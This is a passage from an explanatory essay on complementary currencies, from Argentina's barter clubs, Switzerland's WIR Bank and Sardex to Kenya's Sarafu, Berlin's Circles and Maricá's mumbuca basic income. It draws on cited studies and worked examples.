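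The splits between the networks made forgery harder to control. Members of the Solidarity Network's clubs often accepted the Global Network's notes as equal to their own, and an organizer near Rosario told Saiag that she could not persuade them to stop. The Solidarity Network had kept control of its own printing, but its sellers were giving up goods for notes that anyone could buy cheaply outside. A single national currency would not have solved this, because a note is more profitable to forge if people can spend it everywhere. The West Zone Network's notes were forged too, but Sampayo replaced them quickly, and his network shrank the least of the three.

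Of the possible causes of the clubs' decline, the government's new cash benefit for unemployed heads of household, Jefes y Jefas de Hogar, fits the timing best. It paid 150 pesos a month, and the number of recipients rose from about 5,000 to 1.5 million between May and June 2002. People who had joined the clubs to get food could now buy it in a shop. Those who left also stopped bringing goods to sell, while the notes they had spent remained in circulation. Gómez thinks the benefit reduced membership more gradually, and found that some recipients used it to buy groceries to resell in the clubs, which would have eased the shortage. Others used it to buy forged créditos. No study has compared otherwise similar clubs whose members did and did not receive the benefit, so its effect is uncertain.

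The clubs had been short of food and materials since their early days, so the shortage alone cannot explain why they collapsed in 2002. But it made them vulnerable to all the other problems. Newcomers increased the demand for food without adding to the supply, and extra notes, genuine or fake, did not increase the amount of flour for sale. The members who most needed the clubs also had good reason to leave as soon as the state gave them pesos. Printing notes honestly would have prevented much of the inflation, but the clubs would still have lacked their own source of flour, cooking oil or wire.

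### The surviving clubs and Moneda PAR

Around 700 clubs were still operating in late 2004, and about 300 in December 2006. Gómez estimated that they had about 100,000 participants during this period. In 2007, members of the last market Saiag found in Buenos Aires valued a peso at between 5,000 and 10,000 créditos. People who spent their notes soon after earning them lost little, so the notes could still be useful at that rate, but nobody could have saved in them from 2001.

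Many of the survivors were small, independent clubs whose members already knew each other. Parents at a school for children with intellectual disabilities ran one club and a grocery shop that accepted both pesos and créditos. In a slum that flooded whenever it rained, 200 to 300 people a day traded with leftover notes from any network. Members of such clubs had little opportunity to cheat unnoticed, and one said, "we are all poor, what can we squeeze out of each other?" But the small clubs had less to trade, so many people preferred the larger markets despite the disorder. The small clubs did best when a local government or donor helped supply them.

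The larger West Zone Network also lasted, but it relied heavily on Sampayo. He chose the rules, hired staff to keep membership records, and visited clubs unannounced to check on their coordinators. Members paid for this administration in pesos. When he died around 2010, nobody was ready to take over.

In 2017, Argentine activists launched Moneda PAR, a digital currency based on mutual credit, as the first exchange cards were. Members pay each other by phone, and a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, records their balances. This makes forgery much harder than it was with paper notes and lets the organizers see who is in debt. Moneda PAR is still far smaller than the clubs were in 2002, and members can have trouble spending it. A baker, for example, still has to find someone who will accept it for flour.

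## The WIR Bank, Sardex and the Bristol Pound

The members of WIR in Switzerland and Sardex in Sardinia are mostly established small businesses that buy from each other on credit in their network's own currency. WIR has lasted for more than 90 years, largely because its members own property and sell things other businesses want. Argentina's barter clubs, by contrast, filled up with people who had little to sell. Shoppers used national money to buy the Bristol Pound and similar currencies in Germany and France.

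### How the WIR Bank creates credit

WIR began in October 1934 as a cooperative that aimed to bring small Swiss firms more work and sales. It dealt only in its own currency until 2000, according to Bank WIR (2025), and now also offers ordinary banking in Swiss francs. Its founders took their ideas from Silvio Gesell, a German-Argentine economist who wanted money to lose value over time so that people would spend it. WIR applied this idea until 1948 by charging demurrage, a fee for holding money.

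WIR francs exist only as entries in accounts. Each is nominally worth one Swiss franc, but the bank will not exchange it for one. Suppose Beat, a roofer, wants to build a workshop. The bank takes a mortgage on his house and lends him 100,000 WIR francs, which it creates by recording his debt and crediting his account with the same amount. He pays a builder, who pays an electrician, and the credits circulate among members. Beat earns credits by mending members' roofs and uses them to repay the loan, which cancels them. If he defaults, the bank can sell his house to recover the debt, whereas a member who leaves a simple mutual credit scheme in debt passes the loss on to the others.

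Bank WIR's *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025* confirms that the bank usually lends against mortgages, mostly on residential property, and makes unsecured loans only in exceptional cases, to solvent companies or public bodies. Loans in WIR francs have also been cheap, with interest averaging about 2% on 885 million francs of loans in 1997, according to Studer's *WIR and the Swiss National Economy*. Members can overdraw for short periods without interest, up to a limit the bank sets for each member.

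A translator who has lost her clients and has no house to mortgage would have trouble borrowing from such a bank. The bank has no reason to expect members to buy enough of her work for her to repay an unsecured loan.

### Paying partly in WIR

Suppose Beat repairs a hotel's roof for 2,000 francs, and the hotel pays half in WIR. He spends the 1,000 Swiss francs on wages, taxes and slates from a supplier outside the network, and the 1,000 WIR francs on an accountant in the network. The Veblen Institute's *Currency pluralism and economic stability* (2011) describes half as typical for payments up to 2,000 francs. Some sellers accept a larger share. The bank's magazine let advertisers pay 75% in WIR until the end of 2025 and 100% from 2026, according to WIRinfo (2025).

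Part payment reduces the problem that shops in Ithaca had with surplus HOURS. Beat gets some Swiss francs from every job paid this way, so he can pay his outside costs as long as the WIR share of his income is no larger than the share of his spending that goes to members. It also helps that members sell a range of goods and services, including house painting, hotel stays, used cars and legal services.

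Even so, a WIR franc buys less than a Swiss franc. Stodder (2009), in *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability*, compared the prices of 20 used cars on the WIR website with those of cars of the same make, model and year in Britain. The WIR prices were 47% higher on average. The sample was small and the comparison indirect, but the result fits the bank's history, since members used to sell unwanted WIR francs for fewer Swiss francs until the bank banned the practice in 1973.

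The WIR Bank's refusal to redeem WIR francs for Swiss francs has probably helped the currency last. Some Japanese care organizations went bankrupt after promising cash for time credits, but WIR's members cannot drain the bank by all trying to cash in at once. If they lose confidence, sellers can raise their WIR prices or accept a smaller share of payment in WIR. The members then bear the loss, and the bank survives. It has at times lent too much, causing inflation in WIR, but Stodder thinks sensible overdraft limits have since contained the problem.

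### WIR in recessions

In a recession, banks become less willing to lend to small firms just as those firms' customers start paying late. A WIR member with an unused overdraft can still buy from other members. Stodder therefore expected members to use WIR more when the economy slowed, and tested this with the bank's annual figures from 1948 to 2003.

The test relates each year's growth in WIR turnover (the total that members spent) to Swiss economic growth in the two previous years, controlling for turnover's own recent growth and its long-run relationship with national output. When economic growth was one percentage point lower, WIR turnover grew about 0.75 points faster the next year, a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect partly reversed a year later, when turnover grew about half a point more slowly, although that estimate is less certain.

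If economic growth falls by two points one year, WIR turnover that would have risen by 3% the next year would be expected to rise by 4.5% instead. On the 2003 turnover of 1,650 million francs, the extra 1.5 points come to about 25 million, while two points of growth were worth several billion francs to the Swiss economy. WIR helped some firms through bad years, but it did not stabilize the Swiss economy. Stodder accepts that it is too small to have much influence on national output. In 2003 the stock of WIR credit was about a sixth of 1% of the Swiss money supply.

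WIR turnover responded clearly to unemployment before 1973 but only weakly afterwards. Stodder suspects that the ban on selling WIR francs at a discount weakened the response by making them a poorer substitute for Swiss francs, but the upheaval in currencies and oil prices in 1973 may also have contributed. Some statistical tests suggest that the model omits some causes of yearly changes in turnover. The basic result is still plausible, because Colacelli and Blackburn found a similar pattern in Argentina's barter clubs. In *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits*, Stodder and Lietaer (2016) found that larger firms spend more in recessions because they hold larger WIR balances, while smaller firms pass WIR credits on faster.

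### WIR's long decline

WIR had 814 members in 1948, almost 83,000 in 1997 and 77,668 in 2003. Turnover peaked at 2.5 billion francs in 1993 and had fallen by a third by 2003, the last year for which Stodder could get figures. The bank's balance sheet shows that the decline has continued. At the end of 2025 customers held 352 million WIR francs, 8.7% less than a year earlier and 61% less than at the 1994 peak of 904 million.

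Members spent each WIR franc about 2.1 times in 2003, while *On Velocity in Several Complementary Currencies* (De La Rosa and Stodder, 2015) gives a figure of 2.6. If members now spend these balances at a rate between the two, turnover is roughly 740 to 915 million francs a year. That would be less than half of what it was in 1993, though still far more than most local currencies have ever reached.

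One likely reason for the decline is that ordinary credit has become cheap. The Swiss National Bank cut its policy rate to zero in June 2025, and a low-interest loan that a builder can spend only among members is less attractive when a loan in Swiss francs costs little more.

Bank WIR has lasted for 90 years while the currency it was set up to issue has shrunk, and it no longer needs that currency to survive. *Starkes Zinsergebnis, starke VIAC-Ergebnisse* (2026) reports a profit of 17.7 million francs for 2025 and customer loans of almost 5.7 billion, of which less than 8% were in WIR. Fees on WIR payments brought in 6.1 million. In the first half of 2026 the bank made a further 11.5 million (Bank WIR, 2026).

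### Sardex and closed loops of payments

Sardex started in Sardinia in 2010, when local firms were struggling to borrow after the financial crisis. Its founders modeled it on WIR but left out mortgages and interest. A Sardex credit is nominally worth one euro, but members can't exchange it for euros. The company that runs the network limits each firm's debit according to how much it thinks the firm can sell to other members.

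Suppose a hotel has empty rooms in November and no cash to print brochures. The company that runs the network judges that members would book about 5,000 credits' worth of rooms in a year, so it lets the hotel's balance fall as low as −5,000. The hotel pays a printer 1,000 credits, and the printer spends them on catering for an anniversary party. The caterer doesn't know what to buy, so a broker, whose job is to find trades for members, suggests a staff weekend at the hotel. The caterer pays the hotel 1,000 credits, and all three balances return to zero. The firms have traded 3,000 euros' worth of goods and services without using any euros.

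No two of these firms could have bartered directly, because in each pair only one wanted what the other was selling. Stodder uses a similar triangle to explain WIR. If the caterer had found nothing to buy, it would have been stuck with 1,000 credits and the hotel with a debit of the same size. Credit limits and brokers thus complement each other, since the limit reflects how much a firm is expected to sell and the broker helps it make those sales.

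*Cyclic Motifs in the Sardex Monetary Network* (2018), by George Iosifidis and colleagues, found more such loops in Sardex's payment records than expected if the same firms had traded at random. This is good evidence that credits return to the firms that spend them instead of piling up at the end of a chain. It doesn't show how much of the trade was new. The hotel might have sold some of those rooms for euros anyway, and the brokers may have done as much as the currency to create the loops.

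Brokers are expensive, and like time bank coordinators, they need national money to live on. Sardex charges its members fees in euros, which a working hotel or printing firm can usually afford. A group of people with no euro income could easily copy the ledger but would struggle to pay the brokers.

### Currencies bought with national money

The Bristol Pound ran from 2012 to 2021. People in Bristol exchanged pounds sterling for the same number of Bristol pounds, as paper notes or in an account at the Bristol Credit Union, and spent them at independent local businesses. The scheme involved no lending. The city council accepted Bristol pounds for local taxes, and the mayor, George Ferguson, took his salary in them.

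Suppose Priya usually spends £50 a week on food at a supermarket, but this week she exchanges the £50 for Bristol pounds and spends them at a greengrocer. The greengrocer sells £50 more than usual, the supermarket sells £50 less, and Priya still has a week's food. If the greengrocer then uses the Bristol pounds to buy vegetables from a nearby farm, the farm gains a sale that a more distant supplier loses. The currency has changed who receives Priya's money, but someone who had no money for food still has none. When Beat borrowed from the WIR Bank, by contrast, he could pay a builder with credits that had not existed before.

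Redirecting money can still help a city. If the greengrocer gets enough new customers to hire an assistant, the assistant gains a claim in the form of a wage. The currency therefore helps people without an income only if extra sales lead to extra jobs, and automation would weaken that link. A fully automated shop could double its sales without hiring anyone. Governments can avoid this problem by giving residents convertible money as income, as Maricá in Brazil does, but then the new claim comes from the public budget.

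The Bristol Pound ended because it cost more to run than it earned in members' fees, and its organizers relied on grants to make up the difference. Shoppers had also switched to contactless cards, which were quicker than notes or text-message payments and worked in every shop. Getting Bristol Pounds took extra effort, fewer businesses accepted them, and the only reward for users was knowing that they had supported local traders. Many people in Bristol cared about that, but too few used the currency often enough to cover its costs.

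The Chiemgauer, which a teacher and a group of pupils launched in Bavaria in 2003, gives people more reasons to take part. Businesses pay a 5% fee to change Chiemgauer back into euros, and most of the fee goes to a local club or charity the customer chooses. When a shop returns 100 Chiemgauer, 3 euros might go to a sports club and 2 to running the scheme. The sports club gains a new claim, but it is small, and the shop pays for it out of its sales in the hope of attracting customers.

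Chiemgauer notes are also subject to demurrage. Under the original rules, notes lost 2% of their value each quarter, so someone holding a 50-Chiemgauer note had to buy a 1-euro stamp every three months to keep it valid. A shopkeeper who received the note near the end of a quarter had a reason to spend it at once, perhaps at another local business. Demurrage makes money move faster among people who already have it, but it can pay for something new only if the organizers give the proceeds to somebody.

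France has dozens of convertible local currencies. *Convertible local currencies for the economic development of sustainable communities* (Lafuente-Sampietro, 2024) studies nine of them as tools for local economic development. These currencies should be judged mainly by that aim, which concerns where people spend and what kinds of business they support.

### Who earns easily in mutual credit

Mutual credit is more open than WIR or the Bristol Pound, because a member needs neither a mortgage nor savings to start buying. But members have to earn back what they have spent, and some find this much easier than others. *Transforming or reproducing an unequal economy?* (Barinaga, 2019) is based on six months of taking part in Málaga Común, a mutual credit currency in southern Spain. A group of friends had started it in 2010, and by 2013 unemployment in the province had reached 36%. Every hour of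 labor earned 10 comunes, whatever the work. Members could also sell goods and rent out property.

Diego owned a cottage in the countryside. He let rooms and sold eggs from his hens, and in January 2018 his balance was +883 comunes. One of his tenants was Noelia, a trained physiotherapist who offered massages. She had made 84 sales and only 50 purchases, yet her balance was −700, because rent used up comunes faster than she could earn them. To clear the debt, she would have needed to give 70 hours of massage while buying nothing. Diego also worked, making solar ovens and growing vegetables, but his rooms earned comunes while he did other things, and he could spend some of them on repairs to the rooms.

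There was a smaller gap of the same kind between Blanca and Roberto. Both had sold about one and a half times as often as they had bought, but Roberto had a balance of +186 and Blanca owed 55. Roberto had land where he grew almonds and made honey, which were scarce because the network never had enough food. Blanca baked biscuits and did farm work, which many other members also offered.

Skills helped too, but only if they were scarce within the network, whatever they were worth outside. So many members offered web design that it earned little, while Oscar, who could mend bicycles and electrical systems, was always in demand. He bought a solar oven for 100 comunes before he had earned any, and quickly paid off the debt with repairs and food he cooked in the oven. His hour earned the same 10 comunes as anyone else's, so his advantage was steady demand. A translator or programmer replaced by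 machines would probably be in the same position as the web designers.

Members tried to help each other. Everyone could see everyone else's balance, and Oscar looked for people in debt and bought whatever they were selling. Several members began booking weekly massages with Noelia, and people who used to bring their own food to the Wednesday communal lunch started buying it from Blanca. This was generous, but it meant Noelia depended on neighbors buying massages they might not otherwise have wanted. Some people found being in debt so uncomfortable that they withdrew. One woman, Luisa, made her account inactive because she had a negative balance and didn't know what to offer.

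Barinaga chose the five members to illustrate different ways of earning, so their balances don't show how unequal the whole network was. The count of sales and purchases also ignores their value. But in any such network, members who own a house or land can earn from it without giving up their time, and the others have to work to pay them.

The network was also too small to meet basic needs. It had 724 registered members in January 2018, but about 500 had left or had not traded for over a year. Active members tried to recruit through their friends and political groups, but kept meeting the same people. They also tried to persuade local farmers to join, but this took more time than they had.

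Barinaga suggests three ways to narrow the gap between members: a charge on large balances, a tax on income from property, and a basic income paid in the currency itself, which the Demos currency in Las Palmas has tried. A basic income of 20 comunes a month would have spared Noelia two hours of massage work. But she could have used it for rent only as long as Diego was willing to accept more comunes on top of the 883 he already had.

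## Sarafu in Kenya and Circles in Berlin

Sarafu, a digital currency in Kenya, and Circles, which a cooperative brought to shops in Berlin, gave people tokens for joining. New members could spend these tokens without owing anything, unlike Noelia in Málaga, who could spend before she earned but then had to work off her debt. Neither operator could collect taxes or promised to redeem the tokens from a reserve. But in both places donors funded the exchange of some tokens for national money or food, so neither scheme is a clean test of what tokens can buy without backing.

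### How people got Sarafu

Grassroots Economics, a Kenyan nonprofit, merged 12 local currencies into one in January 2020 and called it Sarafu, the Kiswahili word for currency. Members paid each other by typing codes into ordinary mobile phones. They treated one Sarafu as worth about one Kenyan shilling, or slightly less than a US cent.

According to *Sarafu Community Inclusion Currency 2020–2021* (Mattsson, Criscione and Ruddick, 2022), a new member who confirmed their details with staff received between 400 and 650 Sarafu for most of 2020, and a total of 100 from October. Four hundred shillings would have bought about 7.5 kilos of maize meal. Members could get more tokens only by trading. The first person to accept a payment from a newcomer earned 100 Sarafu (later 50), and by early 2021 everyone who had made at least one payment in the past week received 30.

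In February 2021 Grassroots Economics began charging demurrage of 2% a month. A member with 400 Sarafu paid 8, while someone who made a payment every week received about 130 a month in rewards. Only people holding more than about 6,500 Sarafu would have paid more in demurrage than that.

Between January 2020 and June 2021 the organization created 36.3 million Sarafu, including balances members carried over from the older currencies. That is about 660 for each of the 55,000 registered accounts, or roughly $6 over 17 months. The grants could help neighbors start trading, but they were far too small to live on.

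### Savings groups and donors

Many Kenyans belong to a chama, a group of perhaps 15 to 30 people who pool their savings and lend to each other. Until July 2020, chamas that traded enough in Sarafu could exchange up to half their balance for shillings, with a limit of 30,000 Sarafu a month. Donors, including the Danish Red Cross, provided the shillings. Suppose Amina sells tomatoes for 200 Sarafu and pays the Sarafu into her chama. If the chama exchanges half of them one for one, it gets 100 shillings, which it can lend to a member who needs medicine. Amina therefore has a reason to accept Sarafu even if she doubts that her neighbors have anything she wants.

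Chamas exchanged about 6.2 million Sarafu in this way, equal to about a sixth of all the Sarafu created over the 17 months. From August to December 2020, the most active chamas could instead buy food from local vendors with Sarafu, and Grassroots Economics later paid the vendors in shillings. After that, donors gave chamas shillings or farm supplies directly.

Grassroots Economics also gave water tanks to schools, refrigerators to food shops and maize mills to farming cooperatives in return for accepting its tokens, according to *Community Currencies as Crisis Response* (Mqamelo, 2022). Sarafu had no reserve like the euros that back the Chiemgauer, but some of the most useful sellers had received valuable equipment for accepting it.

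### What the payment records show

*Circulation of a digital community currency* (Mattsson, Criscione and Takes, 2022) analyzes 421,329 payments among 40,657 accounts between January 2020 and June 2021. The payments totaled 293.7 million Sarafu, an average of about 430 per account per month, or the price of 8 kilos of maize meal. Many people hardly took part. *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks* (2026) uses the same records, but only about 24,000 users remain after it excludes payments of less than one Sarafu and anyone who never sent or never received a payment.

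Trade was very local. An algorithm that groups accounts by who pays whom found 37 clusters with at least 100 members, and 96.5% of spending stayed inside them. A rural cluster was probably a village or a few neighboring villages. The average user shared a cluster with about 2,000 others, 66% of whom did a different kind of work. Argentina's poorer barter clubs had too many cleaners and gardeners, but a Sarafu user could often find someone nearby who sold food, drove a motorcycle taxi or kept a shop. As in Sardex, money circulated in loops of two or three accounts more often than chance would predict.

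Savings groups held the most central accounts. A few religious leaders were also central, as were women and people who had used the earlier currencies. Farmers tended to be less central than shopkeepers, food sellers and laborers, even in areas that depend on farming. Sarafu thus circulated through groups whose members already met and trusted each other, and a new scheme among strangers would lack such groups.

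Spending in Sarafu rose almost tenfold in the spring of 2020, when many people in Nairobi's slums lost their incomes because of the pandemic and the Kenyan Red Cross was introducing the currency in one of those slums. Spending fell again in early 2021. Researchers mostly attribute the fall to the recovering economy, but in December 2020 donors had also stopped paying for food bought with Sarafu, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

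*Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money* (Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes, 2022) found that people held the Sarafu they spent for an average of 1.4 weeks. A circulating token changed hands about three times every two weeks in Nairobi and about once every three weeks in rural Kinango Kwale. But 56% of all Sarafu was effectively not circulating.

In October 2020 Grassroots Economics canceled about 27% of all Sarafu in two days, mostly by emptying inactive accounts. Nearly 90% of the canceled tokens had never changed hands. The cancellation affected 73% of accounts in Nairobi, yet Mattsson and colleagues found no discernible response among people still spending there. Many members had evidently taken the free tokens and never used them, so giving everyone tokens had not given everyone purchasing power. Some may have found nothing nearby to buy, and others may have joined only because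 a friend would earn a reward.

### Effects on income and food

Mqamelo ran what may be the first randomized trial of a community currency, with 791 people in Nairobi who already used Sarafu at least once a week. A randomly chosen 389 received 400 Sarafu a week for three weeks in November and December 2020, and the other 402 received nothing extra. The 1,200 Sarafu was worth about $11 at market exchange rates, or $29 after adjusting for Kenya's lower prices. The results below use the adjusted dollars.

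Mqamelo's main estimates are that, after two months, monthly Sarafu income rose by $23.17 and monthly spending on food and water by $28.43. Mqamelo presents these as effects on recipients in general, but they apply only to men because the regression includes a separate term for women. The 95% confidence interval for men's income runs from $0.03 to $46.31, and the interval for their food spending includes zero. For women, the same regression implies that monthly income fell by $17.50 and food spending by about $1. Women made up 52% of transfer recipients, so the average recipient's Sarafu income rose by only about $2 a month.

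Mqamelo suggests that women may have been more cautious during the pandemic. She also notes that more men owned shops or drove motorcycle taxis, which gave them more chances to trade. But the estimates may be too imprecise to need much explanation. For example, men's total spending apparently rose by $16.30, which is less than the rise in their food spending alone.

The paper also reports a $93.51 increase in recipients' account balances, but its balance figures cannot be right. They imply that participants held an average of about $2,800 before the trial. For 791 people, that would total about 90 million Sarafu, more than twice what Grassroots Economics created in the whole period.

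Mqamelo also calculates that recipients' spending rose by $8.28 for every dollar transferred. But spending in the control group, which received no transfers, rose by $6.69 on the same scale. Recipients may have bought things from the control group, as Mqamelo argues, but the control group might have spent more anyway.

The trial did not measure spending in shillings, so even accurate figures could not show whether recipients ended up with more in total. If a woman buys beans with Sarafu instead of shillings, the records show more spending on food although she eats no more than before. She does have some shillings left over, which could matter a great deal to her.

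A later pilot with the World Food Programme in Kitui, a dry rural county, had a better comparison. Some savings groups received nothing, some received cash and training, and others received both plus their own local currency. Grassroots Economics' *Community Inclusion Currencies for Food Security* reports that diets, food consumption and savings improved most in the groups with a currency. Because the last two sets of groups both received cash and training, the design could show what a currency adds. But the announcement comes from the organization that ran the currency and gives no figures for the size of the improvements.

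### From free tokens to vouchers

In 2023 Grassroots Economics settled on a different system, in which each savings group issues vouchers that its members redeem with their own goods or work. In *Affordances of digital and blockchain-based community currencies*, Evite (2025) compares these vouchers to gift cards. In 2024 Evite spent two months with groups in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast. By then, 72 of 74 groups had used vouchers for mweria, a tradition in which members take turns working on each other's land.

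Suppose Amina, Juma and three neighbors each host one day of digging and pay every helper 10 vouchers. Each pays out 40 vouchers as host and earns 40 by helping on the other four days, so everyone ends with a balance of zero. If Juma misses Amina's day, he ends at −10, and Amina, who has paid only three helpers, ends at +10. Juma can clear his debt by bringing 10 vouchers' worth of maize to the next meeting, and Amina is expected to spend her surplus. Sometimes the group's common fund pays a debt instead.

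This is mutual credit, enforced by neighbors who meet regularly. A member who repeatedly fails to help can be suspended. Some people had treated the free tokens similarly. One member told Evite that everyone had started with 400 vouchers, so anyone with 500 knew that the extra 100 "is not yours." A starting grant understood this way is a line of credit, so receiving it doesn't make anyone richer.

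By switching to vouchers, Grassroots Economics accepted that a token needs a specific party to honor it. It also gave up the idea of a free claim, because members now have to provide work or goods in return for what they receive. Mattsson and colleagues describe the single currency as a stopgap that lasted longer than planned because of the pandemic, and Grassroots Economics had favored locally managed currencies before it, so the switch does not simply show that the free tokens failed.

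Voucher users still need shillings. On market days, sellers usually want at least half the price in shillings, even from members of their own group. To buy things from outside, members can use a "commitment pool," which holds vouchers from several groups and sometimes digital dollars from donors. One group exchanged its vouchers for some of these dollars, changed them into shillings and bought seeds. This was possible only because an outsider, Grassroots Economics, had supplied the dollars and was willing to take vouchers for them.

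Grassroots Economics' *Two Years After the WFP Pilot in Kitui* reports that 13 of 14 groups were still active in September 2024, and that the other had stopped meeting because of quarrels. Members had dug terraces, planted trees and bought goats. They could do so much for each other because they had land that needed work. Five translators without land could exchange days of labor just as fairly, but they would have no terraces to dig or crops to harvest.

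### How Circles issues money

Circles went further than Sarafu by promising every member a continuous income. Its software has run since October 2020 on a blockchain now called Gnosis Chain. Members at first issued 8 tokens (CRC) a day each. In mid-2022, Circles raised the rate to 24 a day, or one an hour, and introduced demurrage of 7% a year.

At these rates, the balance of a member who never buys or sells anything would level off at 8,760 ÷ 0.07, or about 125,000 CRC. *Universal basic income on blockchain* (Papadimitropoulos and Perperidis, 2024) gives the time needed as about 14 years, but after 14 years the balance would be only about 80,000 CRC. It would take more than 30 years to come within 10% of the limit. Demurrage at this rate slowly reduces the advantage of early members but does little to stop shops from accumulating tokens.

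Suppose 100 members each spend their 720 CRC a month at five shops, and the shops find nothing to buy with it. After a year, each shop has taken in 172,800 CRC and lost only about 6,000 to demurrage. The shops will probably stop accepting CRC long before demurrage solves the problem of their unspent balances.

### A payment through a chain of trust

Any scheme that pays people for having an account has to stop them from opening several. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) identifies this as a problem for all basic-income cryptocurrencies, including Circles. Sarafu relied on phone numbers and calls from staff. Circles relies on its members, who each issue their own currency and decide whose tokens to accept. A newcomer can start issuing only after three existing members declare that they trust them.

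Suppose Lena wants to buy bread for 10 CRC from Omar, a baker who doesn't know her and won't accept Lena tokens. Omar trusts Mia, so he accepts her tokens, and Mia trusts Lena, so she accepts Lena's. The software finds this chain and carries out two transfers at once. Lena sends 10 Lena tokens to Mia, and Mia sends 10 Mia tokens to Omar. Mia has the same number of tokens as before, but 10 of them are now Lena's instead of her own. If Mia has only 6 tokens that Omar will accept, only 6 CRC can pass through her, and the software has to look for another chain for the other 4.

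If "Lena" turns out to be a fake account, Mia is left with 10 tokens that nobody else may want. The need for trust also limits fraud. Someone could create 50 fake accounts that all trust each other, but they couldn't buy Omar's bread unless a real member trusted at least one of them. If Mia trusts one, the fraudster can pass only that account's tokens to her, and must deceive a real member again to spend the tokens of each of the other 49.

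Trusting Lena in this sense only means judging that she is a real person with one account. She has not promised to bake, clean or repair anything for people who hold her tokens. Her balance never goes below zero, and she never has to earn back what she spends, though supporters call Circles a form of mutual credit.

The system was also hard to run. Searching for chains gets harder as the network grows, and Papadimitropoulos and Perperidis conclude that the mechanism did not work in practice. Slow and unreliable payments discouraged some users in Berlin.

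### The Berlin pilot

A cooperative called Circles Coop ran the Berlin pilot from 2021. It recruited small businesses such as food producers, bicycle repairers, yoga studios and clothes makers. To persuade them to accept CRC, it let them exchange the tokens for euros. The euros came from more than €2.3 million in donations, which also paid the cooperative's staff.

Most of the businesses exchanged 90% of their CRC for euros, according to Papadimitropoulos and Perperidis, who interviewed members of the cooperative and participating businesses in September 2023. The cooperative had hoped the businesses would spend CRC with their own suppliers, but few did. They had bills to pay in euros, and many were already financially fragile. Some also raised their CRC prices so far that other members could no longer afford their goods. A business that can exchange CRC for euros has a reason to charge more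 CRC, especially when its customers got it for free.

Longo, Criscione and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a Blockchain-based Universal Basic Income Pilot*, surveyed 25 participants in the last months of the pilot. Twenty said Circles had let them buy things they otherwise would not have bought, and food and drink were the most popular purchases. Most of the 25 were long-standing, committed members, so they probably liked the scheme more than the average user.

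One of them, whom the researchers call Maria, left her marketing job in May 2023 and began receiving unemployment benefit of €502 a month plus rent. She had been spending CRC on crafts as well as food, but now used them mainly for groceries. She said she felt "part of something that is taking care of me." Her case shows that free tokens can help someone without a wage, provided a grocer accepts them. But if her grocer, like most of the businesses, exchanged 90% of its CRC, donors paid for most of her food.

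A small fashion business called MIRA came closer to testing the tokens without a subsidy, because it accepted CRC for three months before it began exchanging them for euros. The owner wanted to spend them on marketing, graphic design and video editing but struggled to find members who offered these services, so CRC piled up. Maria then agreed to manage MIRA's social media for some of the surplus, but because of bureaucratic problems and the end of the pilot, she did the work unpaid.

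Other members spent their CRC regularly but never thought of offering anything in return, which was reasonable for people who had been promised an unconditional income. Longo and colleagues suggest that the subsidy made such contributions seem unnecessary, since the cooperative appeared to guarantee the income much as a state would. But the cooperative had no tax revenue, and it ran out of funding and closed at the turn of 2024.

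### Circles after Berlin

The Circles software did not depend on the cooperative. Papadimitropoulos and Perperidis counted around 200,000 accounts worldwide in early 2024. The developers of Gnosis Chain were then working on a new version, Circles 2.0, which was meant to let businesses, cooperatives and neighborhoods combine personal tokens into group currencies. A shop could then decide whether to accept one group's currency instead of judging hundreds of individuals. In December 2025, *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* still listed Circles among the currencies that provide a basic income.

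An account can keep issuing 24 CRC a day even if no shop accepts them, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of what CRC can buy. One person involved in the Berlin pilot suggested that the city could accept CRC for public transport and swimming pools. Shops could then spend some of their surplus CRC on staff travel, and the city would bear the cost.

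## Basic income paid in local currency in Maricá and South Korea

Maricá, a city of about 200,000 people an hour from Rio de Janeiro, pays nearly half its residents a monthly income in its own currency, the mumbuca. It funds the payments from its share of Brazil's offshore oil revenue, whereas the cooperative that brought Circles to Berlin relied on donations. Oil platforms produce a great deal with few workers, so Maricá's program is the closest existing case to an income funded by machines. In 2026 South Korea began paying almost everyone in ten rural counties with shrinking populations a smaller income in local currency, funded from public budgets. Both governments could have paid in ordinary money, and it is unclear how much the local currencies add.

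### From a neighborhood bank to a city income

Brazil's local currencies began in Conjunto Palmeiras, a poor neighborhood of Fortaleza. In the late 1990s, residents calculated that they spent about 4 million reais (R$) a month, more than 90% of it outside the neighborhood, according to *Community banks stimulate local development* (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2025). In 1998 they founded a community bank, Banco Palmas, and issued a currency for local shops. They already had a barter club, but *Programas municipais de transferência de renda com moeda social* (Freitas, Gama and Mendes, 2024) reports that it ran short of essential goods, as Argentina's clubs did. Community banks now back their currencies fully with reais.

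In 2013 Maricá's city government began paying 400 families a monthly welfare benefit of 70 mumbucas, the local currency. In 2015 it dropped conditions such as school attendance, and in 2019 it began paying each person instead of each household. The Renda Básica de Cidadania (Citizens' Basic Income) had 42,000 recipients by the end of 2019 and 93,000, or 47% of the population, by 2024.

Recipients don't have to work or look for work, but they must have lived in Maricá for three years and be on the federal register of low-income families, which has an income limit of three minimum wages per household. BIEN, an international basic income network, notes that the scheme does not meet its definition of a basic income. *Welfare Effects of a Permanent Unconditional Cash Transfer Program* (Balakrishnan, Costa and colleagues, 2024) gives the income limit as one reason.

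Suppose Joana lives with her mother and two children, and all four qualify. The city puts 230 mumbucas a month per person on the family's card, or 920 in total. A mumbuca is worth one real, but Joana can't exchange hers for reais. She spends 100 at a grocer, who pays a 2% fee and keeps 98. The grocer can spend the 98 at another registered business or exchange them for reais for another 1% fee, which leaves R$97.02. The Mumbuca Bank, the community bank that runs the accounts, can always make the exchange because it holds a real for every mumbuca.

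The 2% fee goes into a fund for small loans, sewing courses and grants to local athletes, according to Jain Family Institute's *We Take Mumbucas*. If recipients spent their whole basic income at current rates, the fee on first sales alone would raise about R$5 million a year. Time banks and Sardex also needed national money to pay their staff, but Maricá's public budget backs every sale on which it charges a fee.

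The city has raised and lowered the income several times:

| From | Mumbucas per person per month | Monthly minimum wage (R$) | Share of minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 130 | 1,045 | 12% |
| April 2020 | 300 | 1,045 | 29% |
| December 2021 | about 170 | 1,100 | 15% |
| April 2022 | 200 | 1,212 | 17% |
| Late 2023 | 230 | 1,320 | 17% |

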